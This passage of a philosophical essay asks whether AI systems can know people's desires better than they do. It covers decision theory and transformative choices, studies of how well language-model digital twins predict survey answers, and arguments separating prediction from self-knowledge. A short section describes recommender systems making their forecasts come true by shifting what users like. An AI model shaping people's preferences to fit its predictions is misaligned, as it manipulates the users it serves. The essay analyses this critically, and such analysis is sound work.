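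An assistant might similarly find that everything Nora goes back to shares an unnamed feature, and print "Nora wants comfort" because "comfort" was the nearest word. Cappelen and Dever think people could cope with such a system by looking for a familiar content that is close enough, or by adopting a new word for whatever the system is sorting by. If Nora adopted the word, she would defer to the machine about what the word applied to, as Bert defers to his doctor. It would not follow that she had wanted that feature all along, because the feature may explain her choices without being what she wanted when she made them.

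### What would satisfy the person

An AI's advantage is clearest in judging what would satisfy a desire, because much of that depends on facts outside the person. A phone could have warned Callard's traveller about his train as well as a porter could.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, examines how far such help can go. He uses the standard theory of rational choice, on which the expected value of an option is the value *v* of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability *p* and added up:

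EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

An AI can point out options and outcomes that a person has overlooked and improve their estimates of how likely each outcome is. For example, someone who has never eaten shellfish may not realise they have roughly a 3% chance of an allergic reaction. An AI can sometimes also help a person estimate how much they would value an outcome. If a viewer has watched hundreds of films on a streaming service, the service's predictions may narrow down how much she would enjoy a new one. Comparing a film with an evening spent cleaning the bathroom is harder, because there are few records of people choosing between such different things.

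These predictions mostly concern what a person will enjoy, which can differ from what she wants. Suppose the viewer has promised her mother that she will watch a dull film about their home town. If the service hid the film because it correctly predicted that she would not enjoy it, it would still be wrong about what she wanted to watch.

Villiger thinks AI fails altogether with what L. A. Paul calls transformative choices, of which her best-known example is having a first child. Someone who has never been a parent cannot know what it would be like for her, so she cannot tell how much she would value it. Villiger thinks AI fails here even though it could collect the experience of millions of parents, which looks like the ideal remedy.

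Villiger objects that the data would not contain the values she needs. A probability of 0.03 means the same for everybody, but the theory measures value on a scale without a fixed zero or unit. If a parent's value for some outcome is *u*, the same value on the prospective mother's scale is

*v* = *au* + *b*

where *a* is a positive number and *b* may be any number, and nobody knows either. Temperature scales differ in the same way, but we can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit because we know where water freezes and boils on both. To convert between two people's values, we would need two outcomes whose values we could match up, and Villiger thinks there are none. He mentions a less demanding method, in which parents rate their experience in words from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked", but he still concludes that AI cannot make such a choice rational.

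That conclusion may be right about expected value as the theory defines it. But a machine with many parents' ratings of their lives might predict better than the prospective mother how she would rate her own life in five years. She might guess badly because she has no experience of being a parent and can ask only a few friends, who have reasons to sound happier than they are.

Even if an AI correctly predicted that a woman would be glad to have had a child, this would not show that she wants one now. Parenthood can change what people value, so someone who loved parties may come to prefer evenings at home. The prediction would then be about the woman's satisfaction after her desires had changed, and decision theory does not settle how much weight those later desires should have. She could be right to decide against a child even if the prediction was correct.

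### How well digital twins predict people

Researchers have tested prediction more thoroughly than the other two abilities. They build a "digital twin" by giving a language model a person's earlier answers or writing and asking it to respond as that person would.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personalities, abilities and economic preferences. In 19 new studies, 1,784 of these people and their digital twins answered the same questions, which yielded 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. Each twin's score was 1 minus the gap between its answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If a person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the score was 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

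The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for answers picked at random. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion, so the hundreds of other answers added almost nothing to this measure. They did help the model distinguish between people. Across people, the average correlation between the twins' answers and the humans' was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for demographics alone. The higher correlation corresponds to about 4% of the variation between people.

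In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) used the original survey of 2,058 people to compare the twins' answers with the humans' on 17 tasks. Average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, depending on the model. Zhang and Ma compared this with the 71.72% accuracy of earlier researchers' twins. When people repeated the tasks, they matched their own earlier answers 81.72% of the time on average.

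The twins also answered more sensibly than people do. In a vaccine question that tests whether people prefer harm from inaction to harm from action, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. Zhang and Ma report that twins built on five of the models refused it at rates from 0.2% to 9.4%. Such a twin may answer as the person would on careful reflection, but that makes it a poor predictor of what the person will say.

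Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* that digital twins can score well on average simply by describing a typical person. They gave models the posts of 125 Facebook users, had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each user, and compared the results with the user's own personality scores on a scale from 1 to 5. For openness to experience, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 on average, compared with 0.68 for scores drawn at random from population norms. But two small models were off by only 0.47 without reading any posts. GPT-4's error was also uneven, at about 1.1 for the least open quarter of users and 0.2 for the most open quarter. The study measured personality rather than desires, but an assistant that described a typical person's desires in the same way would be least reliable for people whose wants are unusual.

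Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, studied something closer to desires. In their test, 30 people said on two occasions whether they would buy each of 20 products, each with a price. When a small model was given a person's whole survey record, it matched their purchase answers 57% of the time on the first occasion and 56% on the second. Its accuracy rose to about 62% and 63% when it was given only the answers to seven relevant questions, about spending restraint and a taste for distinctive brands, with rules for using them. The people's own two answers agreed in 85% of cases.

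| Study | What the model knew | What counted as correct | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Answers to over 500 questions | The person's answers in new studies | Random answers, and models that knew nothing or only demographics |
| Zhang and Ma, 17-task test | Earlier survey answers | The person's answers on the tasks | An earlier twin score |
| Di Cursi and colleagues | Facebook posts | The user's own personality scores | Population norms, and the model without the posts |
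| Deng and colleagues | Earlier survey answers, whole or selected | Whether the person said they would buy | The person's answer on the other occasion |

Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and Di Cursi and colleagues used even older ones, so newer models may do better. But Deng and colleagues found that larger models reading the full record did not reliably beat the small one. The models may predict poorly partly because survey answers contain too little information about what people will buy, or because the models use those answers badly.

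### The person's own forecast

In all these studies, the twin is right only if it matches the person's own answer, so no result could show that it knew better than the person. To test that, researchers would have to ask both the person and an AI to forecast the person's later choice, or how satisfied the person would be with it, then wait to see which forecast was right.

The purchase study by Deng and colleagues comes closest to testing this. If we treat people's first answers as forecasts of their second, they were right 85% of the time, while the best twin was right about 63% of the time. Even these were forecasts of what people would say, since nobody had to buy the juice.

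Deng and colleagues call the 85% a reference ceiling, but a machine could in principle go above it. Suppose that each person has a usual answer about each product and gives it with probability *q*, independently on each occasion. Their two answers then agree if they give the usual answer twice or the unusual one twice:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.85

This makes *q* about 0.92. A machine that knew everyone's usual answers would be right 92% of the time, and would predict people's second answers better than their first answers do. Its accuracy would be lower if some answers were much steadier than others, though never below 85%. People might do better than 85% themselves if someone asked them what they usually say instead of what they would do today.

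### Being predicted and being known

Razinsky (2023) argues in *Better than they know themselves?* that even an AI that forecast people's choices better than they could would not know them better, because self-understanding differs in kind from prediction. People care about what happens to them and interpret it, and their interpretations become part of what they are like, whereas a machine has only the traces they leave.

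Razinsky's example comes from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who realised at 21 that he was gay. Harari suggests that an algorithm tracking his eyes on the beach might have found this out when he was 14. Razinsky replies that the algorithm would not have known what Harari later came to know, because a person's struggles with such a discovery, or relief at it, help make his sexuality what it is.

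This seems right about the place a desire comes to have in someone's life, but too strong about the desire itself. If the boy was already attracted to men, the algorithm would have detected something true about what he wanted before he did. How much it missed depends on the desire. Nora's thoughts about herself contribute very little to her desire for endive, but much more to a wish to be a philosopher, which is partly a view about how to live.

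A better reason for separating prediction from knowledge is that a machine can correctly predict what a person will say and do without identifying what the person wants. It could have predicted both the words and the journey of Russell's jilted man and still have missed that he wanted revenge.

### Forecasts that change the desire

Razinsky also points out that predictive systems help to bring about what they predict by selecting what people see. Villiger describes how a film service could make its forecasts more accurate either by learning what a viewer likes or by changing what she likes to fit them. If it keeps recommending a kind of film that she finds mediocre, she may grow fond of it, since repeated exposure tends to make people like things more. A year later, the forecast would look excellent, although it was wrong when the service made it.

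The same can happen when a person has no settled preference. Villiger, following Chang, supposes that someone finds tennis and football on a par and commits herself to tennis. From then on, she chooses tennis, as she would if she had always preferred it, so her behaviour does not show that she ever had a decision to make. An AI that told her before she committed that she preferred tennis would have been wrong, but she might have believed it and taken up tennis.

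Researchers could guard against this by withholding the AI's forecast until after the person chooses, but an assistant meant to help cannot always do that. When it tells Biff that the chicory in his old plan is not the chicory he has been eating in London, he may think it over and decide to grow the British leaf. If his plan had kept its old content until then, the assistant was right about what he wanted, but what it told him changed his mind.
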